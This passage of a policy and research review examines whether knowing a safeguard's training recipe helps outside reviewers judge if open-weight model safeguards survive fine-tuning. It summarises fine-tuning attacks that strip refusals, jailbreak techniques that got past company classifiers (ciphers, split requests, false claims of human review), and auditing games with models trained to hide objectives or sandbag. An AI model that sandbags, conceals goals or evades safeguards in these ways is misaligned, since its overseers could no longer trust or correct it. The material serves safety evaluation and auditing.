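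Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to each of three models, using the settings from the original papers. TAR lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Four other methods left the average score within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The remaining two badly damaged the Llama models' general ability, and attacks still produced average scores of at least 0.70.

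A defence's hyperparameters mattered more against a weak attack, which ran for at most 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. With tuned hyperparameters, a defence called Booster lowered the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama 3 base model. Under the full-strength attack, every combination of defence and hyperparameters scored at least 0.82. Knowing the hyperparameters might therefore help a reviewer estimate how well a model would hold up against a customer's slightly contaminated data, but it would not have helped predict what a determined attacker could do.

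In two preliminary tests, larger models were no more resistant to fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples than smaller ones. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the eight-billion version. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B.

All these tests concern refusals. TamperBench did not test models that lack the dangerous knowledge, so its results don't contradict the finding that data filtering outlasts unlearning. The tests also don't cover every way around a refusal. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning also weakened under simple, known attacks that involve no fine-tuning.

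For refusal safeguards, the record of earlier defences is a better guide to whether a new one will hold than the details of the new one. In a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, Casper and colleagues observe that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the most resistance confirmed by outside testing is several hundred steps. This gap is also a reason for some caution about filtering, because the 10,000 steps reported in *Deep Ignorance* come from the group that built the models.

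## Audit exercises that vary what the auditor knows about training

The group that re-tested TAR and RepNoise had the papers, datasets and code from the start, so its work can't show how well the group would have done without them. To measure what training information adds, researchers have to give it to some auditors, withhold it from others and compare the results. In a few audit exercises that come close to this, researchers train a model to misbehave in a concealed way, and an auditor who took no part in the training tries to find out what is wrong with it.

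These exercises concern hidden behaviour, so they bear only indirectly on durability. Durability may not show in a model's answers the way a hidden behaviour can. Training data is also more useful for finding hidden behaviour. A dataset that teaches a model to flatter people is full of flattery, so an auditor who reads it can largely tell what the model learned. A reviewer won't find in a safeguard's training data how many fine-tuning steps the safeguard will survive. The exercises therefore probably overstate how useful the data would be to a reviewer of safeguards.

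### Four human teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an early exercise of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue whatever its scoring system rewarded, even when people wanted something else, and then trained it to conceal this. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report that three of the four human teams that audited the model found the objective.

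That is good evidence that people can uncover an objective that a model has learned to hide, but four teams are too few to show which kind of access matters. Giving or withholding the weights and the training data makes four combinations. With one team for each, a team's result would depend on its skill and luck as well as its access. Even if only the team that failed had lacked some resource, that pattern would occur one time in four if the resource made no difference. The game also included no harmless model, so it couldn't show how often the teams would raise false alarms.

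The same people can't repeat such a game, because they already know the answer. Two later exercises used language models as auditors instead.

### One auditor, with and without the data

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) makes the most direct comparison. In its setting, an auditor for a fine-tuning service has to decide whether a customer chose a dataset to break the model's safeguards. The researchers prepared eight harmful fine-tuning jobs and five harmless ones. Their auditor, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, gave each job a risk score from 0 to 10. It audited every job 20 times with each set of tools, for a total per set of 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of harmless ones.

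In the table, "queries" means questioning both versions of the model, from before and after the fine-tuning. The last column gives the probability that a harmful job scores higher than a harmless one, where guessing would give 0.5.

| What the auditor could use | Harmful jobs caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms | Probability of ranking correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
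| A standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Training data and queries | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Training data, queries and a test adapted to the data | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| All of these, a summary of the whole dataset and Python | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

An auditor who could only query the model did barely better than guessing, while one who only read the training data did far better. Letting the auditor ask free-form queries as well as read the data didn't help, but adapting the standard test to the data did. Some of the harmful models misbehaved only when a request came in a particular form, which the auditor could learn from the training examples.

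The figures at 1% false alarms are less reliable than they look, because the threshold depends on a single false alarm in 100 audits. At this level, auditors caught 4.2% of the harmful jobs with one set of tools and 56.2% when Python was added, but at 5% false alarms they caught 59.5% and 60.1% with the same two sets. The advantage of data over queries is more reliable, since it appears in all three columns. More work on the same information also helped. When ten auditors examined a job with only data and queries, and another auditor reviewed their findings, detection at 1% false alarms rose from 20.3% to 50.7%.

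The scoring penalized auditors for a finding that a durability reviewer would want. One of the five "harmless" jobs was fine-tuning on Alpaca, which had weakened refusals in the experiments of Hsiung and colleagues. If an auditor noticed the weaker refusals and gave the job a high score, the scoring counted it as a false alarm. Egler and colleagues say that auditors with more ways to question the models found more of this borderline damage, so the table may somewhat understate the value of queries.

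The auditor saw only the customer's dataset, so it could learn how someone had tried to break a safeguard but not how OpenAI, whose models the researchers used, had built that safeguard. In the harmful job that the auditor caught least often, the training examples contained no visible sign of their effect.

### One audit, on differently trained models

In *AuditBench*, the researchers vary how they train the models but never show the auditor the method. They chose 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained each into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in two ways. One set of models learned from 3,000 conversations designed to demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other learned from 40,000 synthetic documents that reported invented evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour.

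The researchers then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The milder method, supervised fine-tuning, trained a model to imitate answers with any admission removed. The stronger method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also penalised the original confessions. Training each of the 14 behaviours with each of the four combinations of methods produced 56 models. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct.

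Averaged over the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of models that had learned from documents and had the milder secrecy training, compared with 22.2% for models that had learned from demonstrations and had KTO. The behaviours and the auditor were the same in both cases.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that training on documents makes auditing easier because documents describe the behaviour in words that the model can later reproduce, whereas demonstrations only show it. In the blog post accompanying the first release, they report that before any secrecy training, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and demonstration-trained models on about 9%. Secrecy training with KTO brought both rates down to 2% or less.

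A model that no longer confesses may still be easy to audit. The most successful tool gave the model a large and varied set of plain-text openings to continue, outside the chat format. For models trained on documents, it uncovered the behaviour in 86.6% of investigations after the milder secrecy training and in 82.6% after KTO. The secrecy training had mostly taught these models what not to say in a chat. For models trained on demonstrations, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points after KTO, and nine of the twelve did worse.

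With some of these tools, an auditor can recover part of an undisclosed training recipe by querying the model. In one case, the models had been trained to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the auditor had the model write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor then tested how it treated such people. With the milder secrecy training, the auditor found the behaviour this way in 15 of 16 investigations of the document-trained model and 14 of 16 of the other model.

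Knowing the training method would mainly have helped an auditor interpret a failed audit. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a model has a hidden behaviour, and let s be the chance that an audit finds it if it exists. If the audit finds nothing, the probability that the behaviour exists is

$$\frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

If a model is equally likely to have a hidden behavior or not, and auditors detect the behavior at rate s, the chance that it is present despite a clean audit is about 33% at s = 0.513 and 44% at s = 0.222. A clean result is therefore noticeably weaker evidence for the training recipe with the lower detection rate. This calculation assumes that auditors never suspect a harmless model, which *AuditBench* can't confirm because it contains no harmless models. Knowing the name of the training method would have helped auditors less in choosing tools, since hardly any tool did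 better than chatting with the model in the hardest cases. Access to the full training data would probably have made the audit trivial.

White-box tools did worse here than the best query tools, but this is weak evidence in favour of black-box audits because the white-box tools only read or altered activations. No auditor could fine-tune a model, and fine-tuning was the kind of access that mattered most in the re-tests of TAR and RepNoise.

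The project's own training recipe also contained an error. A scan of 11,060 audit transcripts found that in about a fifth of them the model also wrote the user's next message, and nearly all of these came from models trained with KTO. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to the training data, where on average 11.2% of the KTO pairs used a user's message as the response to learn. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. As with the contaminated data in TAR, the symptom could be found by querying the models, but the dataset was needed to identify the cause.

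### What fine-tuning and a reference model added

Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than one can. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave a team of three or four people five models, two of which were sandbagging. The team first spent 160 person-hours querying the models and reading their activations, and classified one model correctly. It then had 80 more hours in which it could also fine-tune the models. This time it classified two correctly, still fewer than the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin for each model.

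Fine-tuning worked better than that score suggests. Training on one correct worked answer restored full performance in both sandbagging models, although the researchers found this for one of them only after the game, because the team had run out of time. But harmless models sometimes improved too, in one case by ten points on hard science questions, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

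A durability reviewer has less reason to worry about this. If a short fine-tuning run brings out a dangerous ability, the safeguard has failed that test, whether or not the model was concealing the ability. Concealment matters only when the reviewer wants to extrapolate to larger attacks.

Under the rules, the team had no access to the training data or the original models, and could not try to work out which models the five had come from. It could compare them with a smaller model that it knew to be harmless, but the comparison often misled the team because harmless models differed in which prompts improved their scores. One of the five was a copy of the comparison model, padded with layers that did nothing. The team expected a model of that apparent size to perform better, and ended the game 95% confident that it was sandbagging. The scoring rules encouraged high numbers, so the team's true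 confidence may have been lower. If the team had been told where the model came from, it would have known that the model was harmless.

Access to the right starting model was not enough in the exercise of Egler and colleagues. The auditor could always question the model from before fine-tuning, but still caught almost nothing using queries alone. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and a handful of models can't yield detection rates, so the increase from one correct answer to two is weak evidence of how much fine-tuning access helps.

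### The missing experiment

None of these exercises asked reviewers to predict durability. The direct test would give the training recipe to some reviewers but not others, then ask them all to predict how well the same safeguards will survive tampering. A search found no published experiment of this kind.

The outcome would be easy to measure. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a Llama 3.1 model trained with direct preference optimisation gave no harmful answers to a standard set of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, it gave harmful answers to 66.96% of them, and 5,000 examples raised this only to 67.88%. Someone who had seen only the original refusals might have expected much better. Someone who knew how earlier refusal safeguards had fared would have predicted a collapse whether or not they knew how the model was trained, so in an experiment made up of such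 models, pessimistic auditors would do well without that knowledge. The experiment needs safeguards that differ widely in durability, and models trained with filtering, circuit breaking or distillation would provide them.

Four groups of reviewers would be enough to separate the kinds of access. Two would only query the models and two could also fine-tune them, and in each pair one group would receive the recipe. Every reviewer would state a probability p that a safeguard will keep harmful answers below a set limit under a named attack, with a larger budget than the reviewer can afford. The organisers would then run the attack, record y as 1 if the safeguard held and 0 if it failed, and give the reviewer a penalty of

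$$(p-y)^2$$

The most useful comparison is between the two groups that can fine-tune, because the case against relying on queries alone is already strong. The organisers could also vary how much of the training recipe reviewers receive, from the name of the method to the full data, to learn which level of disclosure helps enough to justify it.

Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. If reviewers judged 60% of safeguards correctly without the recipe and 75% with it, a standard calculation gives about 150 verdicts per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Verdicts on the same safeguard aren't independent, so the organisers would want dozens of safeguards as well as many reviewers. Language models could supply most of the verdicts cheaply, but they might recognise a published model and recall how well its safeguard held. Some of the recipes should also contain mistakes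 like those in TAR and *AuditBench*, to test whether reviewers who trust the recipe do worse than those given no recipe.

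## What outside reviewers of frontier models have been told

A few companies have let outsiders review the safeguards of widely used models, and the published accounts list what the outsiders received. These accounts warrant some caution because there are only a handful, the companies chose the reviewers, and most of the accounts were written by the companies or by reviewers bound by confidentiality agreements.

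### Government testers and closed models

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described their work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. Much of it tested the filters and monitors around a closed model, rather than safeguards trained into its weights.

Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it gave both institutes several early versions of its constitutional classifiers, which it uses to spot and block jailbreaks. It also gave them models with protections ranging from none to the full set. Some were "helpful-only" models, which comply with requests that the public version would refuse. The testers could read about the safeguards' design, their known weaknesses and the detailed rules on prohibited requests. They also saw the classifiers' scores, which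 can show how close a failed attack came to succeeding.

The UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received unreleased prototypes, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards so the testers could probe others separately, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. Testing the parts separately meets one of Casper and colleagues' objections to black-box audits.

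Neither company matches each finding to the access behind it, so the right-hand column of this table is partly inference from their descriptions.

| Finding | What the testers probably needed |
|---|---|
| A false claim that a human had reviewed the text got past Anthropic's classifiers | Queries |
| Ciphers and swapped characters hid harmful requests from the classifiers | Queries |
| Harmful text split into innocent-looking pieces evaded Anthropic's particular defences | Safeguard documentation, or a great many queries |
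| An automated system turned a weak jailbreak into one that worked on almost any request | Repeated queries, probably helped by the classifiers' scores |
| Several such universal jailbreaks got past OpenAI's monitors | Repeated queries without being banned, helped by the monitors' reasoning |
| Some product settings let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation | Tests of the complete product |
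| Two security flaws let an attacker take over a ChatGPT Agent session | The released product, after early access to study its design |

Testers could develop an attack on a model with no safeguards, then adapt it to models with stronger and stronger protection. They could also use helpful-only models to measure how harmful the answers from a successful attack would be.

The companies don't list the models' training data or details of their refusal training among the materials they shared, and none of the findings seems to have required either. This is only weak evidence that reviewers can work without knowing how a model was trained, because neither company mentions letting the testers fine-tune a model. The testers also attacked filters that are separate from the model's weights, and the useful documentation for such a safeguard describes the filter.

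A helpful-only model is also a partial substitute for fine-tuning access. It shows what a model can do once its refusals are gone, which is roughly what someone who stole the weights could get it to do. It doesn't show how much work removing the refusals would take, but a reviewer who assumes the thief will manage it may not need to know that.

OpenAI acknowledges that testers at the UK AI Security Institute found some failures that ordinary attackers would have struggled to find. It also reports the institute's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques, and developing it set off so many moderation flags that a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing. The companies don't give jailbreak success rates from before and after the fixes, so readers can't check how much the safeguards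 improved. The institute and NIST (2025), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, both confirmed the work and referred readers to the companies' posts.

### OpenAI's attack on its own open model

The release of gpt-oss in August 2025 raised a problem much closer to that of the two models that refuse equally well. OpenAI was about to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and had to consider what people might do to them afterwards.

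The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, looked fairly safe based on its answers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that it avoided unsafe answers at least 96.7% of the time in every category of the standard test, and at least 97.9% when testers used known jailbreaks. On a harder test with longer conversations, the figure ranged from 69.2% to 96.7% across categories.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI attacked a near-final version of the larger model themselves instead of relying on these scores. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

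They first removed the model's refusals by continuing its reinforcement learning and rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to 0% with only mild adjustment of the settings, and it left the model's general ability intact. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser, biology questions (including WMDP) and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. In a separate run, they trained it on hacking challenges.

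On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the human expert baseline. The fine-tuned model did worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, and it scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of biological capability, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

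OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove gpt-oss's refusals, and argued that the model would not be dangerous enough without them to justify keeping the weights private. The details of the refusal training are therefore largely irrelevant to the case for release, which depends on whether the test attack drew out as much as a real attacker could. A few strong attacks still give only a lower limit on the worst case, though probably a much better one than a short standard attack would.

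Wallace and colleagues also concluded that gpt-oss added little to the risk from open models already available. They fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the models they compared it with. They acknowledge that this understates what those models could do, so the comparison probably overstates the risk that gpt-oss adds.

### What the gpt-oss reviewers saw

OpenAI asked three outside parties to check the method: METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models; SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit; and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received an early draft of the study and unpublished details of the fine-tuning data, and had a one-hour meeting with the study's authors. METR (2025) says it also saw transcripts from the same kind of attack on o4-mini, another OpenAI model.

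METR's list of materials includes neither the gpt-oss weights nor a way to fine-tune them. METR had a detailed description of the attack method but had to rely on OpenAI for the results. SecureBio was more involved and worked with OpenAI to run additional biology tests on the fine-tuned model.

METR used the details of the attack recipe to suggest an improvement. It noticed that ProtocolQA, a test of finding faults in laboratory protocols, might decide the verdict, because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests. METR therefore recommended fine-tuning on data closer to ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added protocols with inserted errors. A reviewer told only that OpenAI fine-tuned the model "on biology data" could not have known that such data was missing. The model still scored below experts after the change, which is more convincing than the same result from the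 original attack would have been.

METR also asked OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability. Reviewers need this distinction to judge whether a safeguard will last. In response, OpenAI published several results for a version of gpt-oss with only its refusals removed.

The review was narrow, however. OpenAI accepted recommendations only if they concerned catastrophic risk, improved the attacks or tests, and could be carried out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. It didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The assumptions about the attacker also left out some plausible cases. For example, METR points out that a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively and publish the result for others to build on.

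METR never learned what score would have counted as High. OpenAI described the decision as holistic and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it shared neither the thresholds nor the reasoning behind them. METR could judge how hard OpenAI had attacked the model, but not whether the results fell below a limit OpenAI had set in advance.

The confidentiality agreement also covered METR's own account, which OpenAI had the right to review and approve. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the published study and the earlier draft. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

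OpenAI and METR disagree even on basic counts. OpenAI reports that it acted on nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight, probably because METR considers its request for clear thresholds only partly met. OpenAI also counts 12 high-urgency recommendations among the 22 it received from all reviewers. METR says that six of its 17 were high-urgency, which would mean the other reviewers made six high-urgency recommendations when they made only five in total. The two organisations must have grouped or labelled the recommendations differently.

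### What "filtered" meant for gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss. The experiments on filtering suggest that, of the model's safeguards, this is the one that might have survived fine-tuning. According to the model card's account of the safety training, OpenAI removed "certain harmful data" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. Wallace and colleagues add that OpenAI reused the filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets by about half. Their description omits the filters' criteria, the share of text removed and how much harmful text the filters missed.

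To see whether cutting biology data from gpt-oss's training had any effect, Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. After the researchers removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would suggest.

This comparison seems to be the evidence behind Casper and colleagues' remark that filtering had been ineffective in gpt-oss, but it tests only the effect of halving some datasets. Wallace and colleagues don't say whether o4-mini's training also used the GPT-4o filters. If it did, the comparison can't show whether those filters worked. There was also no copy of gpt-oss trained on unfiltered data, so other differences between the two models could have hidden a real effect.

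Halving the data may well have achieved little, because a model that reads half of the available text on a subject may still see most of the important facts several times. By contrast, the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* caught almost every relevant document in testing. A reviewer who knew only that OpenAI had "filtered" the biology data might have expected results like those in *Deep Ignorance*, but would have expected much less if they had known about the halving.

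If filtering has left a gap in the model's knowledge, the obvious attack to test is resuming pretraining on biology text. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers might gain little this way, but they infer this from the comparison with o4-mini. METR did not ask for such a run in any of its six high-urgency recommendations. The run would be expensive for a model of this size, though probably within the attacker's budget in the study.

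OpenAI disclosed more than many developers do. O'Brien and colleagues cite several developers that report filtering dangerous material, and say that none gave precise details of what they filtered, how they did it or how well it worked. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic justifies withholding such details by saying that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, including information about training, is commercially sensitive. Its alternative is to show the information to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions.

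### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic announced Accenture as its first partner on 18 September. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that embedded evaluators can observe models during training and follow the decisions about how to build them. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to test safeguards as part of its work. Anthropic added that there were not yet any standards for what these evaluators should be allowed to see.

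Under an arrangement announced on 15 October, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks a proper evaluation requires access to how it trained its models and how their safeguards work. By that standard, METR should be able to learn most of how a safeguard was made.

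Anthropic's outside evaluators are not normally given the model's architecture, customer data or legally privileged material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears architecture details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. It aims to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Not knowing the architecture may matter little to an evaluator who can fine-tune the model through internal tools. But an evaluator with a copy of the weights could infer much of the architecture, so this restriction probably rules out inspecting the weights directly.

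Evaluators who specialise in misuse have less access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers, with METR alone in the highest. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest. Evaluators in that tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the review.

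METR's work inside these companies has mostly concerned other risks. Its list of publications up to 5 November 2026 includes reviews of sabotage, misalignment and automated research. It also includes two three-week exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers found new weaknesses in systems that monitor the companies' own AI agents. Only the gpt-oss review on the list covers whether an attacker could fine-tune a released model for harmful use. Reviewers with employee-like access might well be able to answer that question for other models, but METR has not yet published an example of this.

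OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors in October, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason, employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to volunteer mistakes that never appear in a written recipe, such as the contaminated data in TAR.

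Companies also still choose whether to give outside reviewers access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK institute did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, though it had tested earlier Anthropic models before theirs. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators describe a lopsided relationship with the companies they assess.

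### What evaluators may publish

An evaluator who has been shown how a model was trained may not be able to tell anyone else. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the negotiations, who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. Another person told Reuters that information the companies regard as trade secrets can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

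Under the terms announced on 15 October, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Redaction had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of misalignment risks at four developers. In that report, METR said that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its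 conclusions.

A safeguard's training recipe is closer to the material in the November assessment, because details of data and training methods are useful to competitors. A safeguard review published on these terms might therefore give METR's verdict without the training details behind it. If the model's weights were public, other researchers could still attack it, but they couldn't check the recipe for errors like those the re-testers found in TAR and RepNoise.

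## How much of the recipe rules and proposals require developers to disclose

Anthropic gives METR access under a voluntary agreement, but the European Union's AI Act and a law that Illinois enacted in July 2026 require developers to share some information. Neither law requires a developer to publish a safeguard's recipe, so what outsiders can learn depends on whether they are regulators, auditors, evaluators or members of the public.

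### What European law asks for

Article 53 of the AI Act, which Better Regulation reproduces, requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model, "including its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation". They must give this documentation on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which include training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the data came from and how the developer curated it. For models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the documentation must also cover adversarial testing and changes such as alignment and fine-tuning. Open-source models outside that class are exempt, although anyone can fine-tune them.

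An official who asks can therefore expect at least a description of the pipeline. The annex gives filtering as an example of curation but doesn't explicitly require developers to report how much a filter missed. Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, so what the AI Office learns about a filter won't normally reach outside researchers.

Companies that build products on a model are entitled to less information. Annex XII (as published by Mishcon de Reya) entitles them to information on "the type and provenance of data and curation methodologies", but Article 53 lets the developer protect trade secrets when providing it. The public gets a summary of the training content, for which the Commission has issued a form, the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of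 Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to demand information and access to models began on 2 August 2026.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Its safety and security chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to models with systemic risk and addresses durability more directly. It calls for safety measures that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. Developers who sign the code also send the AI Office a report on each model, outlining how they trained it, what safety measures they took and the limits of those measures.

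According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code also requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is already proven comparably safe or they can't find any after reasonable efforts. Signatories may have to give evaluators access to activations, gradients and the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators should have at least 20 working days for most tests. Evaluators should also receive the training data and past test results, as appropriate for the risk and the type of test.

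The word "appropriate" leaves much room for interpretation. A developer could accept the code and still argue that an evaluator testing refusals doesn't need the safety data. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define what appropriate access means in practice, and their own proposal is partly an attempt to define it.

### What an Illinois auditor may see

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before releasing one, the developer must publish facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Neither requirement covers how the developer trained the model.

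The larger developers must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Neither California's nor New York's law on frontier models requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published.

What the auditor needs depends on what the auditor has to decide. The auditor checks compliance with the Act, which largely means checking whether the developer wrote and followed its own safety framework. The framework has to explain how the developer applies safety measures, reviews whether they are adequate and uses third parties to test them. It must also cover the security of unreleased weights. The Act doesn't specifically require an account of how well a safeguard holds up after the developer releases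 the weights and other people fine-tune them.

Suppose one developer's framework includes a promise to filter virology papers from pretraining and measure how many the filter misses, while another developer promises only "appropriate mitigations". An auditor would need the filter's design, test results and probably samples of data to check the first promise, but much less to check the second. Developers may therefore have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since each detailed promise gives an auditor grounds to ask for more of the recipe.

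The developer can restrict note-taking and copying, and can require the auditor to work on its premises. It must publish the audit report, but may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, provided it describes what kind of material it removed and why. If the state obtains unredacted reports or auditors' working papers, they are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. An outsider may therefore learn that the auditor looked at training data without learning anything about the data.

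The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. This should deter a developer from claiming to have used a filter that doesn't exist, but it probably wouldn't cover honest mistakes like those in TAR and RepNoise.

A federal system might eventually replace parts of the Illinois one. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft bill under which the federal government would license the organisations that audit large developers. The Illinois Act lets a developer comply by following federal rules instead, if those rules include audits at least substantially equivalent to the Act's own.

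### How the proposals grade access

Two proposals from January 2026 are more specific about training information. Brundage and colleagues grade whole audits by how much confidence they justify, while Charnock and colleagues grade the access that evaluators of dangerous capabilities receive. In both proposals, each level includes the access granted at lower levels.

| Proposal and level | Training information | Fine-tuning by the reviewer |
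|---|---|---|
| Assurance level 1 | The company's statements about its training, and an overview of safety measures | No |
| Assurance level 2 | Samples of training logs and subsets of the training data | Not specified |
| Assurance level 3 | The training data, and detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin | Implied by white-box access |
| Assurance level 4 | Inspection of the data, with logs that reveal tampering | Implied by white-box access |
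| Access level 1 | Topics and sources left out, dangerous topics left in, and subjects covered in safety training | No |
| Access level 2 | Nothing further | Yes, on the reviewer's own data |
| Access level 3 | A detailed breakdown of the data, the curation pipeline and the safety datasets | Yes, with the reviewer's own loss function |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first assurance level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level and $1 million or more at the second. An auditor at the first level can't detect a gap between the documents and what the company did, but an auditor at the second level can find one in the areas sampled. A second-level audit might well have found the TAR developers' data contamination if the sample had included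 the retain set.

Their summary of the levels doesn't list fine-tuning by name, although they write that greater assurance will probably require it. This omission is serious for durability, because an auditor could read samples of logs and data for months without testing whether the safeguard survives an attack.

Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning at their second level, which suits a durability review better. They call that level "substantial information", but it includes no more about training than the first, because they found no frontier company that had disclosed more. Their wider list of things a developer might share includes statistics on how much dangerous text got past the filters, but the paper doesn't list them at any of the three levels. An evaluator could receive everything listed at the second level and still not know whether a filter had missed 2% of the relevant documents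 or 20%.

The same level number can also refer to different access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, borrows the three access levels but describes the second as including more detailed documentation of training methods. A developer who promises "level 2 access" could mean either version.

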